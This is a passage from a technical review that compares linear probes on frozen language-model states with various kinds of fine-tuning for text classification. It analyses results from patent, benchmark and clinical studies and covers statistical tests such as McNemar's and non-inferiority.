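where v_y is the token for the correct label. If the model gives "Yes" 0.3 and "No" 0.1, then m is 0.4 and the rescaled probability of "Yes" is 0.75. When "Yes" is correct, the loss of 1.20 consists of 0.29 for choosing between the labels and 0.92 for putting probability on other words. The second part shrinks as the model learns the answer format. Some developers remove it from the start, as in *On the Potential of Large Language Models to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining* (2025), which allows only the tokens "true" and "false" during training.

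The equivalence holds only for one-token labels. A label such as "book a flight" takes several tokens, and the model computes each from a different hidden state. *Koa-decision* (Dai, Pentyala and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding up to 500 new tokens that serve only as labels. It reshuffles which token stands for which class throughout training, so the model has to use the class descriptions in the prompt. Without the reshuffling, the models tended to memorise the tokens and failed on new assignments.

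*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) describes a frozen version, "head tuning", which trains only the output matrix. When restricted to the label rows, this is a prompted linear probe that starts from the label words. The starting point can affect the result of joint fine-tuning, but it doesn't affect a penalised probe trained to convergence, because fitting that probe is a convex problem.

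### Does the starting head matter?

It matters a lot when examples are scarce. Gao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on 16 film reviews per class. They added "It was" and a blank to each review and varied the words that stood for positive and negative. These are mean accuracies over five samples of training data:

| Words for positive and negative | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
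| great, terrible | 92.7 | 0.9 |
| cat, dog | 91.5 | 1.4 |
| dog, cat | 86.2 | 5.4 |
| terrible, great | 83.2 | 6.9 |
| New random head, no added words | 81.4 | 3.8 |

Swapping "great" and "terrible" lowered the score by 9.5 points. The swap changed only the assignment of output vectors, so the starting weights clearly matter here. The comparison with the random head isolates their effect less well because that version also lacked the added words.

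*SALSA* (Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben Zaken, 2025) compared one-token labels with a new linear head on RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another. The version with label tokens converged faster and reached higher accuracy. But both versions used the same training settings, and a randomly initialized head may need a different learning rate from a pretrained one.

With thousands of examples, the advantage can disappear or reverse. In *Punching Above Their Weight*, Sood and Savelka (2026) trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on five multiple-choice tasks with the same LoRA settings. One version had a new head that scored each answer separately. The other had all the answers in its prompt and learned to output the letter of the correct one. The head was significantly better in six of ten comparisons at 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, typically by 2 or 3 points. At 4 and 8 billion,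 none of the ten differences was significant. Sood and Savelka attribute the head's advantage to the training objective, but the inputs differed too, since the version with the head processed each answer in a separate text.

In *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening*, Taherinezhad, Momeni Nezhad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to detect dementia from speech transcripts and found large differences, in both directions, between predicting label tokens and using a classification head. Label tokens did better on four of five open models, with an F1 of 0.83 against 0.75 on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, for example. On the fifth, MedAlpaca, label tokens scored 0.06 and the head 0.82, probably because of a problem with how the model tokenised the labels. The study used only 116 training transcripts and 71 test transcripts, and its head had three layers, so these results are weak evidence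 about a plain linear head.

### The patent study

In a study posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, Yousefiramandi and Cooney of the patent-data company Clarivate compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. One task assigns patents on networked storage to one of five classes, with 1,481 training and 400 test texts. The other uses public patent data and assigns each patent any number of 14 labels, with 1,731 training and 533 test texts. For the second task, they replaced the softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each label, using a threshold of 0.5.

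They stored the backbone weights in four bits and trained LoRA matrices on top. The scores below are micro-F1.

| Backbone | Method | Parameters trained | 5 classes | 14 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Head, rank 8 | 5.6 million | 0.824 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Generative, rank 64 | 45.1 million | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Head, rank 8 | 12.2 million | 0.860 | 0.785 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Generative, rank 64 | 97.3 million | 0.828 | 0.805 |
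| Mistral 7B | Head, rank 8 | 21.0 million | 0.759 | 0.768 |
| Mistral 7B | Head, rank 16 | 42.0 million | 0.826 | 0.772 |
| Mistral 7B | Generative, rank 64 | 167.8 million | 0.853 | 0.819 |
| PatentBERT | Head, all weights | 346 million | 0.854 | 0.801 |

Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that a head is better for single-label tasks, and that generative tuning is competitive only on the 14-label task and only with at least 100 million trained parameters. Their results don't support that threshold. They ran generative tuning on these backbones only at rank 64, and not at the ranks they used for the head. Generative tuning of another model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.81 on the 14-label task with only 32 million trained parameters.

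On AG News, a public set of news articles with four topics and 120,000 training texts, every run that converged scored between 0.91 and 0.93, with no consistent winner. On the patents, prompting did worse than fine-tuning. The best prompted model, Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples in the prompt, scored 0.823 on the five classes and 0.752 on the 14 labels.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney compared several ways of using token states as input to a classification head on Llama-3.2-3B. On the five-class task, the last token scored 0.853 and the mean over tokens 0.864. On the 14-label task, the last token did better, at 0.866 to 0.851. The maximum over tokens was worse on both tasks. A new trainable token at the start of the text scored 0.301 on the five-class task and 0.000 on the 14-label task. Yousefiramandi and Cooney attribute these low scores to the short training, but a simpler explanation is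 that the first token in a decoder can't attend to anything after it, so its state is the same for every text.

The format of the written label had an even larger effect on generative tuning. Mistral 7B scored 0.753 on the five-class task when it wrote the label as a letter, 0.785 as a full name and 0.850 as a JSON list. On the 14-label task, the scores were 0.262, 0.277 and 0.838. Much of that difference arose because the software couldn't extract several labels from free text and counted those answers as wrong.

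The head on Llama-3.2-3B had an expected calibration error of 0.094 on the five-class task and 0.017 on the 14-label task. The second figure is lower partly because most of the 14 labels don't apply to a given patent, which makes "no" an easy prediction. Yousefiramandi and Cooney count calibration as an advantage of the head, but they didn't measure it for generative tuning, which can also produce label probabilities.

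The head on Llama-3.2-3B classified about two texts a second, while ModernBERT, a small encoder, classified about 90. The researchers therefore trained ModernBERT to imitate the larger model's probabilities. On the five-class task, this version of ModernBERT scored 0.845, slightly below the 0.852 it had reached with ordinary fine-tuning. On the 14-label task, it scored 0.851, compared with 0.806 with ordinary fine-tuning.

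### Problems with the patent results

The most serious problem is that the same configuration has several different scores. On the 14-label task, the head on Llama-3.2-3B scores 0.785 in the main results, 0.858 in a rerun and 0.866 on average in the test of token choices. Only the first of these is below the 0.819 from generative tuning of Mistral 7B. The spread of 0.08 is larger than the difference between the two methods on any backbone in the table for that task. This inconsistency also makes the ModernBERT result hard to interpret, because the 0.806 comes from the original runs and the 0.851 from the reruns.

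Some runs of the head failed to learn the task, including three of four on the 14-label task with Llama-3.2-3B, and the averages exclude them. The head could train for up to 20 passes through the data, with early stopping and the best checkpoint kept, while generative tuning ran for five. The two methods also used different optimisers. The labels are unclear too, because the paper lists 14 eye technologies, such as retinal prostheses, but discusses results for classes such as chemistry and electrical engineering.

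Yousefiramandi and Cooney found no significant difference between the best head and the best generative classifier. On the five-class task, p was 0.24, and the 95% confidence interval for the head's lead in F1 ran from −0.010 to 0.050. On the 14-label task, p was 0.51 and the interval ran from −0.003 to 0.047. Both tests compared a head on Llama with a generatively tuned Mistral model, so they couldn't separate the effect of the method from that of the backbone.

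### A frozen backbone on the same patents

In one part of their study, Yousefiramandi and Cooney do compare a frozen backbone with fine-tuning. They put a linear head on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, once with the backbone frozen and once with LoRA. The model had already been converted from a decoder into a text encoder using LLM2Vec, which lets attention run in both directions and trains the model further on unlabelled text.

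| Classifier on LLM2Vec | 5 classes | 14 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, linear head | 0.865 | 0.833 |
| LoRA, linear head | 0.848 | 0.871 |

The frozen version beat LoRA by 0.017 on the five-class task, which is seven of the 400 test texts, but LoRA was ahead by 0.038 on the 14-label task. These scores are the best of four runs, which favours the method that varies more between runs, probably LoRA. Yousefiramandi and Cooney write elsewhere that LoRA gave a "substantial boost" over frozen models, but they give no figures, and the five-class result contradicts this.

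The 0.038 gap could arise because the probe misses information in the frozen states or because the states lack that information. They didn't try a stronger classifier on the frozen states or a prompt, either of which might have closed part of the gap. The result also doesn't carry over directly to ordinary decoders, because LLM2Vec training had already adapted this backbone to summarising whole texts.

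### Rules for a fair comparison

Both methods should get the same labelled examples, including those used to choose settings. A classifier trained on 32 examples has used 1,032 if its settings were chosen on another 1,000. Gao and colleagues made their development set the same size as their training set because a larger one gave a significant advantage.

Each method also needs its own hyperparameter search. Using the same learning rate for both is unfair because a rate that suits a new head may be too high for pretrained weights. The two searches should be similarly thorough, even though probes take much less compute to train.

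Fine-tuning results vary with the random seed and the sample of training texts, so a single run per method isn't enough. Gao and colleagues used five data samples and ran a new search for each. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends at least ten seeds, which is impractical for most studies of large models. The average is the result to report, because the best of several runs overstates what a developer can expect from the next run.

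That average should include failed runs. Three runs at 0.86 and one at 0.30 average 0.72, and leaving out the failure hides a one-in-four risk. A developer would notice the failure on the development set and train again. Evaluating that whole procedure is fair if the rule for discarding a run uses only development scores and the report includes the number of discarded runs and the compute they used. Yousefiramandi and Cooney discarded runs by their test scores, which a developer wouldn't have.

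If the fine-tuned model gets a prompt that states the question, the probe should get one too. Cho and colleagues showed that a template alone can close nearly half of the gap between the two.

Two baselines that are easy to run help interpret the comparison. A logistic regression on word counts shows how much of the task depends on vocabulary. If it comes within a point of both the probe and the fine-tuned classifier, the task is a poor test of either. A zero-shot baseline, in which a strong model gets the question but no labelled examples, shows whether training a classifier is worthwhile.

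The zero-shot baseline has become hard to beat on some tasks. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested five zero-shot systems on ten sets of social-media texts in five languages. The systems included GPT-6 Luna and several "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. The best three averaged about one point of macro-F1 below small encoders fine-tuned on the dataset being tested. On individual datasets, either approach won by as much as 22 points. The zero-shot systems beat encoders fine-tuned on a different dataset by 8 to 15 points on average.

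### A paired test on 400 texts

Suppose a fine-tuned classifier and a probe label the same 400 test texts. They are both right or both wrong on 360 of them. Of the other 40, only the fine-tuned classifier is right on 23, and only the probe is right on 17. The fine-tuned classifier is therefore ahead by six texts, or 1.5 percentage points of accuracy.

The standard test here is McNemar's, which leaves out the 360 texts and checks whether the other 40 split more unevenly than chance would explain. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each of the 40 would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of 23 or more favouring a given classifier would be 0.215. Doubling this, because either classifier could have come out ahead, gives p = 0.43, so equally accurate classifiers would often produce a split at least this uneven.

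*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an approximate version of McNemar's test. Its statistic here is (23 − 17)²/(23 + 17) = 0.9, so p = 0.34. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious and favour a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives p = 0.35 here.

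A confidence interval is more informative. The standard error of the difference is

√(23 + 17 − (23 − 17)²/400) / 400 = 0.0158

or 1.58 points. The 95% interval for fine-tuning's lead is therefore 1.5 ± 3.1, or from −1.6 to 4.6 points. Testing both classifiers on the same texts helps considerably. If each had an accuracy of about 86% and they had used separate sets of 400 texts, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

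The test compares two trained classifiers rather than two training methods, so it doesn't account for how the results would change with another seed. Such changes can be large, as in the patent study, where a rerun moved a score from 0.785 to 0.858. The test also assumes that the texts are independent. If many come from the same author or conversation, the calculation should treat each author or conversation as a unit, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) does.

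### Showing that a probe is good enough

A p-value of 0.43 doesn't show that the classifiers are equally good, because almost any two classifiers would show no significant difference on a small enough test set. The data are also compatible with fine-tuning being 4.6 points better, which could matter a great deal.

Researchers use a non-inferiority test to show that a method that uses less compute is accurate enough. They first choose a margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept to save that compute. *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains that the null hypothesis is that the new method is worse by more than the margin, so researchers must reject this hypothesis for the method to pass. With too few test texts, the method fails the test instead of passing by default.

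Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses a margin of 2 points of accuracy. In the example, that margin means testing whether the data rule out a lead of 2 points or more for fine-tuning. They do not, because the observed lead of 1.5 points is only 0.5 below the margin, about a third of a standard error (p = 0.38). The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval is 4.1 points, and it would have to be below 2 to rule out such a lead.

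Equivalence is a stronger claim, because it requires ruling out a large difference in both directions. The usual method is a pair of one-sided tests, which is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely within the margins. The example's interval runs from −1.1 to 4.1 points, so it fails this test as well. Non-inferiority is enough to justify replacing fine-tuning with a probe, since it is fine for the probe to be better.

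These tests need more data than most comparisons have. If the two classifiers were equally accurate and exactly one of them was right on 10% of texts, about 1,550 test texts would give an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a 2-point margin. If fine-tuning were 1.5 points better, the same chance would require about 25,000 texts, because the true difference would be close to the margin. Piccolo and colleagues also used a 2-point margin, chosen after they had seen the average scores. Even with ten datasets and an average gap of about one point, they could not rule out that fine-tuning was 4 to 5 points better.

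## Results when training and test data are alike

In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of one model on 17 English datasets, following most of these rules. They gave every method the same labelled texts and drew the test texts from the same dataset as the training texts. They also ran non-inferiority tests with a margin of half a point of accuracy, but set that margin after seeing some of the results.

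The model, RoBERTa-large, is an encoder with 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional hidden states. It was pretrained to predict masked words from the words on both sides. Templates for this model therefore contain a blank, such as "It was ___." after a review, and a classifier can use either the hidden state at the blank or the model's scores for the label words there.

### Seven classifiers on one encoder

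The study's main comparison covers four frozen methods and three kinds of fine-tuning:

- *Plain probe.* A penalised logistic regression on the last layer, using either the first token's state or the mean over tokens.
- *Prompted probe.* The same regression on the last-layer state at the blank in one template.
- *Many-view probe.* A logistic regression on the states at the blank in 16 templates and 12 layers, or 192 states per text. To keep this manageable, it uses only the 32 directions along which each state varies most.
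- *Closed-form classifier.* A larger system that also uses only frozen states, described below.
- *Full fine-tuning* and *LoRA*, each with a new linear head.
- *Prompt-based fine-tuning.* This trains every weight through one template and uses the label words as the head, as Gao and colleagues did.

Eleven of the datasets cover reviews, news topics, question types, opinion phrases and subjective or objective sentences. Uddin and colleagues call these the development datasets because they developed the closed-form classifier on them. They fixed the templates for the other six, the held-out datasets, before running anything.

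The main experiments used 512, 2,048 or 8,192 training labels, or the whole dataset if it was smaller. Follow-up experiments used 64 labels, 128 labels or 16 labels per class. Every method also had 1,024 validation texts for choosing settings, or 16 per class in the experiment with 16 labels per class. Fine-tuning ran for about 768 steps at each of two learning rates and kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy.

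### A classifier without gradient steps

"Closed form" means a formula gives the classifier's weights directly. For each text, the system runs the encoder on the plain text and on eight templates. From each run it takes two states at each of the top 12 layers, which makes (1 + 8) × 2 × 12 = 216 vectors. It also collects the scores of the label words from 16 templates, including those eight, so each prediction takes 17 passes through the encoder.

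One family of classifiers uses linear discriminant analysis. This method assumes that the states of each class k form a cloud around a mean μₖ and that all the clouds have the same covariance Σ. The score of a class is

sₖ(h) = μₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − ½ μₖᵀ Σ⁻¹ μₖ + log πₖ

where πₖ is the share of training texts in that class. In one dimension, with a variance of 1, equal shares and class means of 2 and 0, a state of 1.5 scores 1 for one class and 0 for the other (leaving out the equal log terms), a probability of 0.73. The score is linear in h, so on a single state this is a linear probe with a different fitting rule. A covariance matrix for 1,024 dimensions has far more entries than 512 texts can pin down, so the system blends the estimate with a simpler matrix.

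Kernel ridge regression, the other main family, compares a new text with every training text. The most successful version measures their similarity as

k(x, x′) = (1/V) Σᵥ exp(−‖xᵥ − x′ᵥ‖² / (g mᵥ))

Here V is the number of vectors (216), xᵥ is one of them, mᵥ is the median distance for that vector and g sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The classifier's prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities and is not linear in the hidden states. The weights are A = (K + ρI)⁻¹Y, where K holds the similarities between training texts, Y holds their labels and ρ is the strength of the penalty.

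The system can also start from the label-word scores P₀, fit the kernel to what those scores leave unexplained, Y − βP₀, and add βP₀ back when predicting. The possible settings give 113 candidate classifiers. The system chooses one or averages several, based on their results on the validation texts and in cross-validation on the training texts. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the templates and the code and ran the experiments.

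### Accuracy on the development datasets

These are mean accuracies in percent. The column for 2,048 labels leaves out one dataset that is too small.

| Method | 16 per class | 64 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-word scores alone | – | 87.25 | 87.40 | 87.44 | 86.97 | 87.56 |
| Plain probe | – | 77.32 | 81.64 | 87.21 | 89.38 | 91.32 |
| Prompted probe | – | 86.48 | 88.10 | 90.09 | 91.11 | 92.54 |
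| Many-view probe | – | – | – | 92.46 | 93.31 | 94.07 |
| Closed-form classifier | 90.03 | 91.30 | 92.37 | 93.77 | 94.29 | 94.99 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.71 | 87.82 | 90.69 | 93.22 | 93.95 | 94.65 |
| LoRA | 86.24 | 88.35 | 91.20 | 93.42 | 93.87 | 94.63 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 90.50 | 91.91 | 92.84 | 93.85 | 94.29 | 95.08 |

With 512 labels, the plain probe was 6.0 points behind full fine-tuning. Adding one template cut the difference to 3.1 points, and using more templates and layers cut it to 0.8. Without templates, the many-view probe used 12 layers of the plain text and reached only 89.7%, so the extra layers were not enough on their own.

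The closed-form classifier was slightly ahead of full fine-tuning and LoRA at every training size, and passed the non-inferiority test against both. It passed against prompt-based fine-tuning only with 512 or more labels. With 512 labels, Uddin and colleagues ran three paired comparisons with full fine-tuning on each dataset, 33 in all. The closed-form classifier was significantly better in nine and worse in none, and the other 24 showed no significant difference. Against prompt-based fine-tuning, it was significantly better in five and worse in six.

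### How the ranking changes with more labels

The plain probe did worst when labels were scarce, although probes have a reputation for doing best there. It was 10.5 points behind full fine-tuning with 64 labels and 3.3 points behind with 8,192. With 64 labels it was also 10 points behind the label-word scores, which need no trained classifier. For the prompted probe, the difference from full fine-tuning was 1.3 points with 64 labels, 3.1 with 512 and 2.1 with 8,192.

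With few labeled examples, whether a method used the label words mattered more than whether it froze the backbone. The closed-form classifier and prompt-based fine-tuning, which use the label words, both scored above 91% with 64 labeled examples. Full fine-tuning and LoRA, which start with a randomly initialized head, stayed below 89%. Their scores also varied a lot between runs. On TREC-6, a set of questions in six categories, full fine-tuning with 64 labeled examples had a standard deviation of 12 points across three runs.

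The differences were largest in the experiment with 16 labels per class. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the closed-form classifier averaged 92.4%, prompt-based fine-tuning 89.9%, LoRA 82.7% and full fine-tuning 77.2%. This experiment is also the fairest test with few labels, because the experiments with 64 and 128 labels still used up to 1,024 validation texts.

The number of labels a probe needs also depends on the backbone. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) trained spam probes on Qwen-3 decoders with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and probes on the larger models needed fewer examples of spam. Doubling a set of one to ten real spam messages by adding messages written by GPT-4o-mini raised AUROC by 0.026 for the five best probes, about as much as doubling it with real messages. Expanding the set 10- or 20-fold with generated messages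 produced worse probes than doubling it, probably because the probes started to fit the style of the generated texts.

### Tuning on the development datasets

Uddin and colleagues developed eight versions of the closed-form classifier. They ran the first on only a few datasets and scored the other seven on the development test sets. With 512 labels, the second version averaged 93.07%, slightly below full fine-tuning. The fifth averaged 93.26%, level with full fine-tuning but still below LoRA. New prompt templates for four datasets then raised the average to 93.55%, and a larger set of templates for every dataset raised it to 93.77%. The team chose those four datasets after seeing their test results, but used only training and validation data to write and select the templates. The template changes therefore produced all of the classifier's lead over LoRA and most of its lead over full fine-tuning.

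Much less effort went into optimizing the fine-tuned models. They followed one fixed procedure, and the lower of the two learning rates for full fine-tuning was selected in 76 of 96 cases, so an even lower rate might have worked better. Prompt-based fine-tuning used only one template, while the closed-form classifier used 16. Nobody has tested prompt-based fine-tuning with several templates on these data.

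The held-out datasets are a cleaner test. Three have star ratings from one to five (SST-5, Yelp-5 and Amazon-5), two have topic labels with 10 and 14 classes (Yahoo-10 and DBpedia-14), and one, CoLA, has sentences labeled as grammatically acceptable or not. The first six rows show accuracy with 512 labeled examples.

| Dataset | Plain probe | Prompted probe | Closed-form | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
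|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 41.75 | 51.19 | 56.20 | 53.14 | 52.31 | 55.44 |
| Yelp-5 | 51.54 | 61.13 | 62.27 | 61.53 | 60.24 | 63.63 |
| Amazon-5 | 47.00 | 59.40 | 59.57 | 58.71 | 57.07 | 59.19 |
| Yahoo-10 | 64.40 | 70.15 | 69.49 | 69.18 | 69.31 | 70.60 |
| DBpedia-14 | 95.30 | 98.17 | 98.31 | 98.39 | 98.61 | 98.59 |
| CoLA | 78.01 | 72.96 | 78.62 | 80.31 | 80.12 | 80.09 |
| Mean, 512 labels | 63.00 | 68.83 | 70.74 | 70.21 | 69.61 | 71.26 |
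| Mean, 8,192 labels | 69.52 | 72.02 | 73.89 | 74.28 | 73.68 | 75.19 |

The closed-form classifier was 0.5 points ahead of full fine-tuning with 512 labels and 0.4 points behind with 8,192. Both differences could easily be due to chance, since six datasets give wide intervals. Prompt-based fine-tuning did better, with a lead of 1.3 points at 8,192 labels (90% interval 0.6 to 2.0). The extra templates in the final version of the closed-form classifier had raised accuracy on the development datasets but made almost no difference here.

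The ordinary prompted probe did surprisingly well on these datasets. With 512 labels, it beat full fine-tuning and LoRA on Amazon-5 and Yahoo-10, and it also beat prompt-based fine-tuning on Amazon-5. Without CoLA, it averaged 68.0%, compared with 68.2% for full fine-tuning and 67.5% for LoRA. Choosing the better of the plain and prompted probes for each dataset would have raised the average over all six to 69.7%, equal to LoRA and half a point below full fine-tuning. On the development datasets, the same rule would have left the probe 2.8 points below full fine-tuning.

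One possible reason is that, with 5 to 14 classes, 512 labels provide only about 37 to 102 examples per class, too few for fine-tuning to gain much. With 8,192 labels, full fine-tuning outperformed the prompted probe on all six.

The many-view probe performed strongly on the development datasets but averaged only 67.4% here with 512 labels, less than the probe on a single template. It may have discarded too much information by reducing each state to 32 numbers, which matters more when there are many classes to separate.

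### Opinion phrases, long reviews and grammar

MPQA, a development dataset of short opinion phrases, was hard for the frozen methods. With 512 labels, the plain probe reached 75.8%, the prompted probe 81.3% and the closed-form classifier 87.4%, the same as full fine-tuning. LoRA reached 88.3% and prompt-based fine-tuning 88.7%. With 64 labels, prompt-based fine-tuning was 4.5 points ahead of the closed-form classifier, but the other two kinds of fine-tuning were far behind both. Uddin and colleagues suggest that prompt-based fine-tuning adapts the hidden states in a way that a classifier on frozen states can't match, though they didn't test this directly.

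On long IMDB film reviews, the closed-form classifier scored highest, at 93.9%, while the three kinds of fine-tuning scored between 93.0% and 93.2%. With 8,192 labels, the four methods were within 0.3 points of each other. Adding a single template lowered the linear probe's accuracy on IMDB from 88.1% to 86.5% with 512 labels, and also lowered it on long Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. The plain probe could average over all the tokens of a review, while the prompted probe used only the hidden state at the blank. The many-view probe reached 92.5% on IMDB, so templates helped when the classifier could also use several layers.

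With 512 or more labels, every kind of fine-tuning beat every frozen method on CoLA. Full fine-tuning beat the closed-form classifier by 1.7 points with 512 labels and by 2.3 with the whole training set of about 7,500. Templates helped little because RoBERTa doesn't reliably fill the blank with a word that describes the sentence's grammar. The label-word scores alone were right on 45% of the sentences, while always choosing the larger class would be right on 69%. The plain probe, at 78.0%, was 5 points better than the prompted one and almost as accurate as the closed-form classifier. With 16 labels per class, full fine-tuning scored 69.9%, the closed-form classifier 61.2% and prompt-based fine-tuning 57.8%. None of these was clearly better than always choosing the larger class, so their ranking is weak evidence of which method learns grammar best.

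### Failed runs, time and storage

Uddin and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if its best validation accuracy was within one point of always choosing the most common class. This happened in 4 of 264 full fine-tuning runs, 20 of 264 LoRA runs and no prompt-based fine-tuning runs. Choosing the learning rate on validation data removed all but one of the collapsed LoRA runs. The closed-form classifier never collapsed in 329 runs. Repeating one of its runs on the same hardware and software gave identical predictions.

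That stability required much more computing time. On SST-2, fitting the closed-form classifier took 8.9 minutes with 512 labels and 19.0 with 8,192, while one run of full fine-tuning took about two minutes. Even when the fine-tuning time includes runs at both learning rates, the closed-form classifier took 2.3 to 4.8 times as long. It also needed 17 passes for each prediction instead of one.

The system's storage needs depend on which classifier it selects. Discriminant analysis takes a few megabytes in its simplest form. Kernel regression keeps all 216 vectors for every training text, which takes 0.45 gigabytes with 512 labels and 7.2 gigabytes with 8,192. A full fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa-large takes 1.4 gigabytes, and the LoRA matrices take about 3 megabytes. A two-class linear probe on one state stores 1,025 numbers, or about 4 kilobytes, and needs one pass through the model per prediction.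 The savings usually associated with probes apply to this simple version, which was also the least accurate.

How close the closed-form classifier comes to fine-tuning also depends on the encoder. On RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the same model, it was within 0.12 points of the better of full fine-tuning and LoRA on two datasets. On BERT-large, it fell behind by 1.7 points on SST-2 and 0.5 on news topics. Uddin and colleagues think this is because RoBERTa's states at the blank carry a much stronger signal than BERT's.

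### Medical records and radiology reports

RoBERTa is small by current standards, and it is an encoder, whereas most developers now use decoders. Comparisons on decoders are less thorough, and their results conflict.

Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, used the records of 6,739 patients at Stanford hospitals. They converted each record into a plain list of measurements, treatments and other events, and predicted 15 outcomes, such as a long hospital stay, an abnormal laboratory result or a new diagnosis. They fitted a logistic regression to vectors from a frozen Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a decoder trained further so that its vectors summarize whole texts better. They also fine-tuned the same model with LoRA and a classification head, and trained the related decoder Qwen3-8B with LoRA to answer yes or no.

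With 128 examples per class, the probe on the frozen model had an average AUROC of 0.733, compared with 0.717 for the LoRA version with a classification head and 0.719 for the generative LoRA version. The 95% intervals were about 0.09 wide, so these results don't establish that the probe was better, but fine-tuning clearly brought no large gain. With only eight examples per class, the LoRA version with a head scored 0.573 and the generative one 0.632, so starting from the model's own answer words helped here too.

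The fine-tuning experiments used at most 128 examples per class, though some of the tasks had tens of thousands of labels. With all the available data, the probe scored 0.769, while a decision-tree model based on counts of medical codes scored 0.777. On records like these, considering a simpler baseline can matter more than choosing between a probe and fine-tuning.

A study of radiology reports seems to strongly support the opposite conclusion. In *Selective Fine-Tuning of GPT Architectures for Parameter-Efficient Clinical Text Classification*, Irany and Akwafuo (2026) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on 70% of 50,000 reports to recognise those that mention a definite or possible disease.

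| What they trained | Parameters | Test accuracy | AUROC | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 1,500 | 67.5% | 0.45 | 12.8 |
| Head and last layer | 7.1 million | 91.0% | 0.96 | 15.0 |
| All weights | 124 million | 96.2% | 0.94 | 35.2 |

The first row is not a credible result for a linear probe. A classifier that always predicted "negative" would have done almost as well, since 67% of the reports were negative, and an AUROC of 0.45 is worse than chance. All three versions used a learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for pretrained weights but very low for a new head, so the head probably barely learned the task. A logistic regression trained to convergence on standardised states might have done much better.

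The last two rows make a more useful comparison. Training one layer was 5.2 points less accurate than full fine-tuning but took less than half the time. Even this comparison needs some caution, because the paper reports an F1 of 0.99 for the fully fine-tuned model, which is impossible with an accuracy of 96.2% and about a third of the reports positive.

In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a frozen medical decoder with 27 billion weights to sort hospital admissions into seven groups of diagnoses. Their linear probe correctly classified 88.9% of 2,047 test admissions, compared with 86.5% to 88.4% for three smaller models trained for this kind of task. But the probe also had laboratory results and medications, while the other models had only the doctors' notes. On a more lenient measure that accepts closely related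 diagnoses, a probe with only the notes scored 91.3%, just below the 91.7% of the best trained model. These results show that a probe on a large model can compete with smaller trained models, but they don't show how much fine-tuning the large model would have added.

### Other tests on decoders

LoRA had a clear advantage over linear probes in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which trained classifiers to spot names, dates and other details that a model had made up. Unlike ordinary text classifiers, these judge parts of an answer instead of the whole text. On long factual answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.854, and a linear head with LoRA had 0.894. At a false positive rate of 10%, the probe caught 59% of the made-up details and the LoRA classifier caught 68%. LoRA had the higher AUROC in all eight combinations of two models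 and four test sets, by 0.01 to 0.05. On mathematics answers from Llama-3.3-70B, however, it caught slightly fewer errors than the probe at the same false positive rate, 65% compared with 69%.

Probes did better than fine-tuning in a study of preferences between two texts. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, gave a model two texts and a question, such as which summary is more coherent. They ran the prompt twice, once ending in "Choice 1" and once in "Choice 2", and took the final state each time. After subtracting the average state for each ending, they fitted

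p(choice 1 is better) = σ(w·(h₁ − h₂))

where σ turns a score into a probability. Taking the difference removes whatever the two states have in common, such as the general topic of the texts, and leaves mainly what depends on the choice.

With 5,000 training examples, these probes beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. The difference was large for judgements of text quality and much smaller for common-sense questions. Maiya and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning needs more labels to learn judgements of quality because they are more subjective. They expect fine-tuning to overtake the probe eventually. But on text quality, the fine-tuned models did worse than even a probe fitted without labels, so their training may have gone badly.

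Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, also found that probes beat LoRA when nine open decoders rated the novelty of research ideas from one to five. Each model first wrote its reasoning, and a logistic regression then classified the last-layer state at the end of that reasoning. The probes reached a macro-F1 of only 20 to 25 out of 100, while picking one of the five classes at random gives up to 20. The paper justified its choice of token with test results, and most other positions scored lower. Because the scores are so close to chance, the ranking of the two methods is weak evidence about tasks that the models can do.

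### Which method won under which conditions

The table compares methods only where they shared a backbone. It leaves out the novelty ratings and the head-only run on GPT-2 because of the problems described above.

| Condition | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain last-layer probe, 64 to 8,192 labels, development datasets | Full fine-tuning ahead by 3.3 to 10.5 points | Uddin and colleagues |
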